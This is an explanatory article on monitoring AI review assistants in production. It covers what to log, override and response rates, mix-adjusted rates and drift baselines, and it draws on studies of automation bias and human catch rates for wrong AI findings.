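# Monitoring AI review tools in production: override rates, unsupported-finding rates and drift thresholds

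## What an AI review assistant does, and how it can get worse

An AI review assistant is a deployed AI system that examines a piece of work and reports problems in it for people to act on. The work may be a change to a program, a contract, an insurance claim, a medical scan or a scientific paper. Each reported problem is called a finding and normally points to its evidence, such as a line of code, a clause or a region of an image. A person then accepts the finding, rejects it or leaves it alone. Monitoring means continuing to measure the tool once it is in service. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, explains that tests before launch are not enough because an AI system may treat the same input differently on two occasions, and because real use brings inputs and interactions that a controlled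 test leaves out.

These tools already handle a lot of work. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, posted in March 2026, Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and more than 12,000 organizations run it automatically on every pull request (a proposed change to a body of code). In e-discovery, the search through documents for evidence in a lawsuit, ComplexDiscovery's *From deployment to discipline* (2026) reports a small survey in which 34 of 49 respondents worked in organizations that deploy language models. Ten of those 34 organizations had no consistent rules for the models' use. A broader legal survey by the consultancy Secretariat (2026) found that 91% of respondents had used generative AI in the past year, with growing use in document review. In medicine, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*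 (2026) counts about 1,450 AI-enabled devices with US marketing authorization, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, though not all of them are review tools.

AI assistants are also used in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper. For the next conference, AAAI plans to give each paper one AI review and two human reviews in the first phase. The AI review would not count as a vote on acceptance.

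### One document, from arrival to outcome

This example uses an invented tool and made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Each week the tool reviews 500 documents, such as supplier contracts, and reports 1,000 findings. People record a decision on 800 of them and nothing on the other 200. At the start, 10% of the findings, or 100 a week, are wrong, meaning that a careful expert would reject them. Of these, 50 are unsupported, meaning that the clause they cite does not exist or does not support them. The other 50 cite a real clause correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

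When a contract arrives, the software first gathers context, such as the company's purchasing rules and an earlier contract with the same supplier. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar step at the software company Atlassian, where a new pull request triggers the tool to copy the code repository and collect the change, its title and description, and any linked tickets. The software also converts files at this step. The AAAI system, for example, turned every PDF into text and gave the model both versions. If a page is lost at this step, the model cannot report a problem on it.

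The software then sends the context to a model with a prompt, the written instructions that set out the task, the review guidelines and the form of the answer. The model returns candidate findings, which most designs filter before anyone sees them. Atlassian uses two filters. First, a second language model judges whether each comment fits the code change, answering true or false. A smaller model then removes comments that look vague or unlikely to lead to a fix. Atlassian trained that smaller model on more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labeled by whether developers had resolved it. If developers used to ignore a certain kind of correct warning, the filter may learn to remove it. In the AAAI system, the model checked its own draft review for unsubstantiated claims and revised it. A separate quality check followed, and a person inspected the critical judgments.

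A person then decides what to do with each remaining finding. The correct answer may become known much later, when the software fails, the supplier disputes the clause or the patient returns to hospital, but often it never does. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for deployed systems tend to arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or not exist at all, and this shortage causes most of the difficulty in monitoring.

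### What to log

Nobody can reconstruct these steps afterwards from the findings alone. Each one needs its own entry in the log.

| Step | What to log | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Work arrives | Identifier, kind of document, length, time | A change in the mix of work |
| Context gathered | Sources retrieved; the input the model actually read | Reviews of half a document |
| Model called | Model requested, model that answered, prompt version, settings, errors, time taken | Which change preceded a bad week |
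| Findings returned | Each finding and the evidence it cites | Whether the evidence exists |
| Filter applied | Filter version; findings dropped, with reasons | Real problems thrown away |
| Person decides | Decision, reason, time taken | Whether anyone checked |
| Outcome known | Later result, tied to the finding | Whether the decision was right |

Standard logging software covers the middle of this table well but barely covers the bottom. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for log fields so that different tools record the same things the same way. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, as well as fields for the retrieved documents, the amount of input and the reason the model stopped writing. It has a field for the prompt's name but none for its version, so a team that edits a prompt without renaming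 it must record the edit some other way. It also has no dedicated field for what a person did with the output.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which is still in development, requires the name of the requested model whenever it is available but only recommends recording the name of the model that answered. A team that logs only the required fields may therefore not know which model produced a review. Recording the full text of inputs and outputs is optional, and the document warns that this text probably contains personal data, which is a serious concern for contracts or medical records. A company that cannot keep the text can still keep a page count, an input size and a digital fingerprint of the file. These will show if a review covered only part of a document, but they will not let anyone recheck a finding later.

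Recording what the human reviewer did takes deliberate effort. GitHub took one step with *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026), an update that separates people who engage with Copilot's reviews from people whose work only passes through them. The equivalent for the invented tool would be a record of whether someone opened the finding, how long they spent and what they chose. This record has to share an identifier with the model's entry, because a decision that nobody can match to a prompt version is of little use for finding out what went wrong. Participants in NIST's workshops named logs scattered across systems as an obstacle.

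### Precision, recall and the empty cell

Every possible problem in a document falls into one of four groups, according to whether it is real and whether the tool reported it. Here is a starting week for the invented tool:

| | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Real problem** | Correct findings: 900 | Missed problems: unknown |
| **No real problem** | Wrong findings: 100 | Correct silence: nobody counts it |

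Precision is the share of findings that are correct. It uses only the left-hand column and equals 900 / (900 + 100), or 90%. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool reports. It uses only the top row and equals 900 / (900 + missed problems). Recall is 90% if the tool missed 100 problems and 50% if it missed 900, but the week's findings would look the same in both cases.

A respectable overall score can hide poor precision. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. It passed the usual test, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. An oversight committee then asked how often the model's flags were correct, and found that most were wrong. Staff soon learn to ignore alerts if only one or two of the ten they receive each week are correct.

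Ordinary use shows only part of even the left-hand column, because people do not respond to everything. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit, a popular review tool, had left on code in 239 open-source projects. Developers had replied to 31,073 of them, about 9%. They accepted 36.4% of the comments they answered and rejected 56.3%, but 42% of the rejections were of valid comments that the developers did not want, such as a request for error handling in a prototype. In 7,570 rejections, the developer said that the supposed defect was not there. Even if the developers were right every time, the share of false alarms among all 332,693 comments could be anything from 2% to 93%, because any number of the unanswered comments could be false alarms.

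Developers who don't reply to a comment may still have fixed the code and moved on. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found that Atlassian's engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so they also invited explicit feedback on comments that engineers found particularly useful or useless. They judged the tool's practical value by whether engineers changed the commented lines in the next version of the code, assuming that good comments lead to changes. In one week of July 2025, engineers changed the lines after 38.7% of the tool's comments and 44.45% of human ones. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) points out that industrial studies commonly rely on signals of this kind. These signals measure how developers respond, but a developer can change a line for an unrelated reason or follow bad advice.

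Missed problems leave even less of a trace, since there is no finding for anyone to accept or reject. They surface when someone else reads the same work. In the first phase of AAAI-26, each AI review was accompanied by at least two human reviews. Among committee members who answered the conference's survey, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Most companies adopt a review tool to avoid a second full reading. At Atlassian, pull requests with comments from the tool had 2.87 human comments on average, compared with 4.45 for those without. The company reasonably counts this as a saving in effort, but it also means fewer independent remarks that might expose what the tool missed.

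### How the service gets worse

Telling whether a tool has become worse requires a baseline, which is the level of a measure during a period when people checked the tool and found it acceptable. Drift is a lasting move away from that level. Control limits help to distinguish it from ordinary week-to-week variation. Participants in NIST's workshops listed setting baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice, so a team will probably have to work out its own numbers.

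The most visible decline is a rise in wrong findings. A new model may read clauses too literally, or a search component may start to fetch the wrong policy document. Reviewers notice these errors, at least for a while, because they receive the findings.

A rise in missed problems can look like an improvement. Suppose the owners of the invented tool tighten its filter, which now removes 80 wrong findings a week and 300 correct ones. The tool then reports 620 findings a week, 20 of them wrong, and precision rises from 90% to about 97%. Reviewers are happier and have less to read, but 300 real problems a week go unreported.

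Some reviews fail outright or cover only part of the input. A request may time out, a long contract may exceed the amount of text that the software sends, or a scanned table may turn into gibberish. AAAI's organizers had to convert a few papers by hand because of unusual graphics, and survey respondents complained of misread equations and tables. Coverage is the share of reviews due that the tool completed on the full input. It needs separate attention because a log that records only findings shows nothing for a crashed review, a missed problem or a sound document. GitHub, for example, reports that Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews and presents this as restraint, which it may well be, but a log of findings alone could not confirm that.

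The last form of decline is in how people review the findings. People who have accepted two hundred good findings in a row may stop opening the evidence for the next one, and people tired of bad alerts may dismiss them unread. One workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues used "interpretive drift" to describe how users change their behavior as they work with a system. More wrong findings can then reach decisions even if the model, prompt and documents stay the same.

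### When the work changes and the tool does not

A measure can also move away from its baseline because the incoming work has changed. Suppose the suppliers in the invented example adopt a new contract template that removes half of the real problems. The tool behaves as before, catching the same proportion of real problems and raising the same number of false alarms per document. It now produces 450 correct findings and 100 wrong ones each week, so the total falls from 1,000 to 550 and the wrong share rises from 10% to 18%. Reviewers will probably also reject a larger share of findings and spend less time on each contract. If the template removed mainly the easy problems, recall will fall too.

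The same thing happens when the mix of work changes. In the CodeRabbit data, developers rejected 35.8% of the answered comments about functional defects as invalid, but only 25.1% of those about maintainability. A team that moves from tidying old code to building new features could therefore see more invalid comments even if the tool stays the same. In hospitals, the mix of patients can change too, and IHI warns that a model validated on last year's data may no longer fit this year's population.

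This is why the log needs to record the kind and length of each document, and why a baseline split by kind of work is safer than a single average. The split helps to find the cause, but the change is still harmful because the reviewers in the example face almost twice the proportion of wrong findings. They may start to trust the tool less, even though nobody has changed it.

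## Counting human overrides

When a review tool gets worse, the people who use it should start to reject more of what it reports. An override is a recorded human decision that rejects or changes something the assistant reported. The override rate is a fraction:

override rate = overrides / findings on which a person recorded a decision

In a normal week, people record a decision on 800 of the invented tool's findings and override 92 of them, so the override rate is 11.5%. The rate leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Researchers can plant errors to test whether people notice them.

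### Which findings to divide by

Some dashboards divide by all findings, which gives 92 / 1,000, or 9.2%. Others divide by the findings that people saw. If reviewers opened 920 of the 1,000, that rate is 10%. Each of these figures is correct, but if a team switches denominators, its override rate will change even if the tool hasn't.

The rates also change in different ways when reviewers get busy. Suppose reviewers record only 400 decisions one week. They might skip findings at random, or they might skip the ones that look fine and still reject all the bad ones.

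| | Decisions | Overrides | Overrides per decision | Overrides per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 800 | 92 | 11.5% | 9.2% |
| Busy week, people skip at random | 400 | 46 | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| Busy week, people skip what looks fine | 400 | 92 | 23.0% | 9.2% |

The tool is equally good in all three rows. To see what happened, the team also needs the response rate, which is the share of findings that received a decision. It drops from 80% to 40%. Multiplying the response rate by the override rate gives overrides per finding, which in a normal week is 11.5% × 80% = 9.2%. Dividing overrides by decisions is the better default because a finding that nobody judged provides no evidence either way, but the response rate belongs on the same chart.

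People may not decide on Friday's findings until the following week, so the override count for the most recent week can be too low. A team can avoid this by grouping findings by the week the tool reported them and waiting a fixed time, say 14 days, before calculating the rate.

The denominator of a rate can be much smaller than the data set collected. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied a GPT-4-based review bot at the home appliance maker Beko. They extracted 4,408 of the bot's comments but based their main result on 1,408, leaving out comments that predated Beko's rule that developers must label each one and comments that still had no final label. Some comments had arrived after developers closed the pull request, so nobody had a reason to answer them.

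### Rejections, edits, silence and reversals

The clearest override is an explicit rejection, where the reviewer marks a finding as wrong or unwanted. A partial edit keeps the finding but changes part of it. Correcting a typo and lowering the severity are both edits, so the log should record which field changed to avoid mistaking spelling corrections for bad findings.

A finding that people ignore lowers the response rate but is not an override, because nobody recorded a decision. If silence counted as approval or rejection, ignored findings would outweigh the recorded decisions. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments that three AI tools left in 341 open-source Python projects. Developers had not marked 15,652 of them as resolved, and only 1,056 of those had received any reply.

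A reversed verdict concerns the whole document. Suppose the invented tool also labels each contract safe or unsafe to sign, and a lawyer refuses to sign one it labeled safe. The lawyer may have no individual finding to reject, because the problem may be something the tool never mentioned. Reversals therefore need their own rate, with the week's 500 documents as the denominator. Fifteen reversals would be a rate of 3%. Adding them to the 92 overridden findings would mix a count of documents with a count of findings.

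The log should also record a reason for each override, because counting every unresolved comment as a mistake by the tool would greatly overstate its error rate. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions under unresolved comments and sorted them by what the developers had said. In 114 cases, the developer had accepted the comment but not closed the thread. In 112, the developer said the code was written that way on purpose. In only 67 did the developer say the suggestion was incorrect, including four where the tool had invented something about the code.

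The reason for an override also determines the fix. If reviewers reject findings because the cited clause doesn't support them, the team should look at the model or the search component. If the findings are correct but nobody cares about them, the team can switch off that kind of finding. *BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 137 users of an internal code review tool at ByteDance. About 11% complained of incorrect comments and about 12% of correct but unnecessary ones. One developer gave a thumbs-down to a comment that objected to an unexplained number, 100, in the code, even though the comment followed the company's coding standards.

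In August 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting people choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason when they resolve a Copilot comment. This separates most wrong findings from unwanted ones. For contracts, a slightly longer list would help, with separate choices for a clause that does not support the finding, a wrong conclusion from a real clause, a risk the company accepts and a problem someone has already handled. If the list is much longer than that, busy people will probably pick whatever is at the top.

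Beko required developers to label each comment. They labeled 73.8% of the 1,408 comments "Resolved", meaning that they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3% "Won't fix", meaning that the comment was faulty or impossible to implement. They labeled the remaining 5% or so "Closed", meaning that they left the comment alone for some other reason. Counting both "Won't fix" and "Closed" as overrides gives a rate of about 26%. Requiring a label nearly eliminates missing responses. However, developers could not close a pull request while a comment was still open, and Cihan and colleagues warn that some may have clicked "Resolved" when another label was correct.

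### When nobody clicks "reject"

Many tools have no reject button, or have one that people rarely press. Their owners look for signs of approval or disapproval elsewhere.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the easiest option. Few people click them at ByteDance or Atlassian, so ByteDance treats the results as a supplement. The people who do click may also be unusually pleased or annoyed. GitHub nevertheless relies on two signals from live use of Copilot's reviews, these reactions and whether developers resolve the flagged issues before merging the code. When GitHub moved to a stronger reasoning model, positive feedback rose by 6% and reviews took 16% longer, which the company considered worthwhile. GitHub does not give the number of reactions or the starting rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many more developers were satisfied. The company itself can still learn something by comparing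 the same signal before and after a change.

A comment resolved before merging was not necessarily accepted, although resolution sounds like firmer evidence than a thumbs-up. Cynthia and colleagues count a comment as resolved if someone marked its discussion thread as resolved, which happened to 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. A developer can close a thread after fixing the problem or after deciding that the comment is nonsense. Unless the developer also gives a reason, the two cases look the same in the data. Counting resolved threads also misses the 114 accepted comments whose threads stayed open.

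Other measures are based on the code rather than the comment thread. Atlassian's figures, 38.7% for its tool RovoDev and 44.45% for human comments, are code resolution rates. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues counted a comment only if engineers changed the lines and resolved the issue in the next commit (a saved set of changes). RovoDev produced over 54,000 comments in a year, but these rates cover a single week, which is too short to show much about the trend. The measure is also partly circular, because Atlassian trained one of RovoDev's filters on which earlier comments engineers had resolved. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* cites a similar resolution rate, near 40%, for AutoCommenter, which checks code at Google against written best practices.

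ByteDance uses a looser test that a computer can run every week. Sun and colleagues call it the outdated rate:

outdated rate = comments seen in a one-week window whose flagged lines later changed / all comments seen in that window

ByteDance's outdated rate is the share of comments seen by someone for which a later commit changed any line in the flagged range. Leaving out comments that nobody saw is an advantage over dividing by everything the tool wrote. But the rate would rise if ByteDance flagged longer blocks of code, even if the comments stayed the same, because a longer block is more likely to change for some other reason. GitHub has already moved Copilot's comments from single lines to longer blocks, which makes them easier to read.

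ByteDance tracked the outdated rate for 18 weeks on code in Go, one of its main languages. For the first ten weeks the rate stayed at around 15%, even though the share of correct comments, which staff checked by hand on daily samples, was rising. This is a good reason not to use the outdated rate as a measure of correctness. The rate reached 26.7% in week 18, compared with 35% to 46% for comments by human reviewers. ByteDance looks at both the share of correct comments and the outdated rate before it keeps or drops a type of comment, and aims for roughly 65% correct and 25% outdated over 14 days.

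A stricter test checks whether the code changed in the direction the tool proposed. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, which covered suggested edits in 300 open-source projects. They counted a suggestion as adopted only if the line changed, the new code shared more terms with the suggestion than with the original, nobody undid the change and the project merged it. By this test, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. The test may miss cases where a developer agreed with the warning but fixed the problem another way, so the adoption rate probably understates how often people agreed.

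| Study | What counts as success | Denominator | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihan and colleagues | Developer labels the comment "Resolved" | 1,408 labeled comments | 73.8% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread resolved | 54,713 comments | 71.4% | – |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | Lines change and the issue is resolved in the next commit | Comments in one week | 38.7% | 44.45% |
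| Sun and colleagues | Any flagged line changes later | Go comments seen in one week | 26.7% | 35–46% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Merged code moves toward the suggestion | 88,011 AI and 25,673 human suggestions | 16.6% | 56.5% |

The tools, projects, years and definitions all differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one of them. The 73.8% and 16.6% figures are not measurements of the same thing. The human column shows that even comments by colleagues often lead to no change, so an AI rate of 38.7% does not mean that the other 61.3% of comments were wrong.

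### How far a changed line can mislead

Measuring how often a changed line means a solved problem requires knowing whether the problem is still there. To determine this, Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, used small synthetic Python programs. Each of 441 review concerns had a history of later edits, and hidden tests showed whether the defect remained after each edit.

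In one example, a reviewer points out that a function accepts a quantity of −3 when it should reject anything that is not positive. The first edit only reformats the line. The second rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The third moves the check into a helper function and rejects both, and the fourth changes the helper so that it accepts zero again. A rule that looks for changed lines marks the concern as resolved after the first edit and never reopens it, so that status is correct only between the third and fourth edits.

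Across all the histories, the defect was still present at 631 of the points that Alenezi checked. The changed-line rule marked 460 of these, or 72.9%, as resolved. This matches Copilot's resolution rate only by coincidence. The rule was wrong after all 194 cosmetic edits and about 82% of the 145 partial fixes. It also missed nearly every case in which a later edit brought the defect back. In another 41 cases, it marked a fixed defect as unresolved because the fix added code around the commented line without changing the line itself. Only about half of the points that the rule marked as resolved were actually resolved.

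Alenezi states that the study does not measure GitHub, Copilot or developers' behavior. The 72.9% depends on how many cosmetic edits, partial fixes and relapses Alenezi chose to include in the histories. In a company where developers rarely reformat code, the error could be much smaller. The mechanism should still apply, though, because a rule that checks only whether text changed cannot distinguish a repair from a new layout. The same problem would arise with contracts, where a supplier may renumber or reword a clause without removing the risk.

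Running tests worked much better. With three tests per concern, rerun whenever relevant code changed, the share of remaining defects marked as resolved fell to 11%. It was 37% when the only test was the reviewer's own example, because a partial fix could pass. Writing three tests for every finding would be impractical for most companies, but they could do it for the serious findings and for a small random sample of the rest, to learn how inaccurate their simpler signal is.

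### Why the rates do not travel

Another company's override rate is a poor benchmark, even when both companies use identical definitions. At Beko, the share of comments labeled "Resolved" ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another, with the same bot and labels. The teams may have had different code, different standards or just different habits with the label.

Differences between tools are also hard to interpret. Functional defects made up about 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex but only 18% of Copilot's, which dealt more with documentation and alternative ways to write the code, so Copilot's higher resolution rate may partly reflect easier requests. The interface also matters. Cynthia and colleagues found that people acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change, compared with 64.6% of those without one. A new "apply" button could therefore lower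 the override rate without making the findings more accurate.

Within a single tool, rates vary widely by the kind of finding. ByteDance's outdated rate was 27.6% for comments about null pointers (code that uses a value that may not exist), 18.9% for unexplained numbers and 5.9% for variable naming. These gaps partly reflect how much developers care about each kind of problem, so the rates can't be used to rank the kinds by accuracy.

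Such gaps also allow the overall override rate to change while the rate for each kind of finding stays the same. Suppose the invented tool reports missing clauses, which are easy to verify, and interpretations of clauses, which leave more room for argument. People override 4% of the missing-clause findings and 24% of the interpretations. The table shows a normal week, then two weeks with a different mix of contracts.

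| | Missing clauses | Interpretations | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 20 of 500 (4%) | 72 of 300 (24%) | 92 of 800 (11.5%) |
| More interpretations, same tool | 12 of 300 (4%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 132 of 800 (16.5%) |
| Fewer interpretations, worse tool | 42 of 700 (6%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 72 of 800 (9%) |

In the middle row, the total rises by five points even though people override each kind of finding as often as before. The bottom row is more dangerous because the total has fallen below its normal level even though both rates have risen. A team that watches only the total would conclude that the tool had improved.

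ByteDance's results show a deliberate version of this effect. From week 14, the company removed types of comment that performed poorly, and the outdated rate climbed. Dropping the weakest types raises the overall rate even if the tool writes every remaining comment exactly as before. Developers benefit from seeing fewer unwanted comments, but the model is no better at finding null pointers.

The usual correction is to apply each week's rates to the normal mix of findings:

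adjusted override rate = sum over kinds of (share of that kind in the normal week × this week's override rate for that kind)

In the normal week, missing clauses make up 500 / 800 of the decisions and interpretations 300 / 800. With these weights, the middle row gives 0.625 × 4% + 0.375 × 24% = 11.5%, as expected. The bottom row gives 0.625 × 6% + 0.375 × 30% = 15%, so the decline is visible again. The plain total should stay on the chart because it shows how much disagreement reviewers face. The correction works only for kinds of finding that the team has separated, and each extra split leaves fewer decisions to count. With ten interpretations in a week, one more override raises their rate by ten percentage points, so small groups need several weeks of data or control limits wide enough to allow for chance.

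## Whether people's overrides reveal a failing tool

The override rate depends on the people as well as the tool. Let e be the share of findings that are wrong, and c the catch rate, which is the share of wrong findings that people override. Let f be the share of correct findings that people reject anyway, perhaps because they misread the clause or don't care about the problem. Wrong findings that people catch make up e × c of all decisions. Correct findings make up 1 − e of them, and people reject a share f of those, so:

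override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

In a normal week for the invented tool, 10% of findings are wrong (e = 0.10), and people override 70% of the wrong findings (c = 0.70) and 5% of the correct ones (f = 0.05). Assume the 800 findings with a recorded decision contain the same proportion of wrong ones as the full 1,000. People then override 56 of the 80 wrong findings and 36 of the 720 correct ones, for a total of 92 overrides, or 11.5% of the 800.

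Now suppose that the share of wrong findings doubles to 0.20 while the catch rate halves to 0.35, because reviewers have got used to clicking "accept". They override 56 of the 160 wrong findings and 32 of the 640 correct ones, for a total of 88 overrides, or 11.0%. The override rate has hardly moved, but the number of wrong findings that people accept has risen from 24 a week to 104.

| | Wrong findings | Catch rate (c) | Correct findings rejected (f) | Override rate | Wrong findings accepted |
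|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 80 | 70% | 5% | 11.5% | 24 |
| Worse tool, equally alert people | 160 | 70% | 5% | 18.0% | 48 |
| Worse tool, less alert people | 160 | 35% | 5% | 11.0% | 104 |
| Same tool, stricter people | 80 | 70% | 10% | 16.0% | 24 |

In the last row, the tool is as good as before, but reviewers now reject 10% of its correct findings, perhaps because a new manager has told them to reject minor ones. If the reviewers had not changed their behaviour, the share of wrong findings would have to rise from 10% to about 17% to produce the same override rate. Splitting the rate by reviewer can help identify the cause. If the rise comes from one or two people, the cause is probably a change in those people or in their work. A rise across the whole team could come from the tool or from a new instruction, and the reasons recorded with the overrides may show which.

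The formula can be written as f + e·(c − f), so each extra percentage point of wrong findings raises the override rate by c − f points. That is 0.65 in a normal week but 0.30 after the catch rate has halved. If people rejected wrong findings no more often than correct ones, the override rate would stay at f however bad the tool became. Very different situations can also produce the same override rate. With f at 5%, a rate of 11.5% could come from a tool with 7% wrong findings and reviewers who catch them all, or from a tool with 40% wrong findings and reviewers who catch about a fifth.

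### Physicians and a failing heart-sound tool

Whether this is a practical problem depends on how people behave when a tool gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on this. Its 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each sound. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited the recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

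Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override and every incorrect answer followed the recommendation. The catch rate was therefore 58%, and participants followed the other 42% of the wrong recommendations.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a technique known as cognitive forcing. The researchers expected this to help people catch errors, but it made no difference overall. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52%, against 65% for the others. The accuracy of their first, unassisted answers stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. Final accuracy in the last three blocks was lower than this unassisted accuracy because people were giving up correct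 answers after seeing wrong ones from the AI.

After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants (six people) reported the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Among participants who answered first, confidence in their own initial judgment had dropped by the third block, but trust in the AI was not clearly lower until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

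Eighteen of the study's 48 participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, although adjusting for experience did not change the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The fall to 0% coincided with the mismatched pictures, and the design cannot separate their effects. The failure was also unusually abrupt, from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In a hospital, a tool might decline slowly or erratically, and physicians would have other information about the patient but less time. Accuracy also counts correct recommendations that people accepted, so the accuracy figures do not show whether the catch rate fell from block to block, but they do show that it was far too low once the tool had failed.

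### Automation bias in other tasks

Automation bias is people's tendency to favor suggestions from automated systems. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

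| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is not quite a catch rate, because the scale has several categories and a radiologist could reject the AI's suggestion but choose another wrong category. Diagnostic Imaging noted that the study also had no condition without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the same radiologists would have misjudged alone. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats such evidence as a signal that needs further testing, not as proof of how large the harm is. It also describes a trial in which a model's erroneous advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy,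 so training alone may not fix the problem.

Experience seems to help, but results differ on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when shown false AI findings. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, so it does not overturn the mammography result, in which very experienced radiologists were also misled.

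*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of people checking AI answers and behavior. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. For each item, it used the most common answer from three people. On the items that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, people without AI help were right 36.7% of the time. When Sonnet showed them three possible answers with reasons, this fell to 20.6%. A second method split each task into parts and had Google's model Gemini fill in the parts it was confident about. On the items that Gemini got wrong, this method reduced accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%.

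Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second, because people did better on the items that the models got right. In a review tool, such deference would lower both c and f. People would catch fewer wrong findings and reject fewer correct ones, so the override rate would fall and the tool would appear to have improved.

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so the comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the drop. An earlier study by an overlapping group, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found no such drop. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, and accuracy on the questions the model got wrong rose by 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They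 used a different model and only 191 questions, chosen because the model was unsure of its answers. People may find it easier to reject a model's answers on such questions, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be certain that this explains their different results.

Part of the problem may have nothing to do with AI, because people are also influenced by a colleague's earlier judgment. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two effects in a randomized experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. Teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

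When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks ended up about 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given it, and 0.3 points (22%) further away if they thought an AI had. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers therefore left many errors partly uncorrected under either label. The result is relevant to review tools because a wrong finding, like a harsh mark, reports a fault that isn't there. But each teacher judged only one piece of work, and real reviewers rarely get a list of the correct answers.

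*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people learned to distrust a bad assistant over time if they were told whether each answer was right. With this feedback, they went along with a consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they went along with the correct assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. The experiments used short conversations about difficult reasoning questions, but contract reviewers are usually in the same position as the people without feedback, because they seldom learn whether a finding they accepted was correct.

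People can notice individual errors and still fail to notice a decline. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 82% of participants said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's results, and 93% did so if the researchers had warned them about errors beforehand. These figures are much higher than the 12.5% and 37.5% in the heart-sound study, but these participants only had to remember seeing a mistake, whereas those in the heart-sound study had to recognize that mistakes had become more common. Asking reviewers whether the tool makes errors is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is getting worse.

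### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A team can measure the catch rate directly by placing findings it knows are wrong (seeded errors) among the assistant's own. If the team plants 20 wrong findings and people override 14, the estimated catch rate is 70%. Planting problems in the contracts themselves is a different test, which measures what the tool misses.

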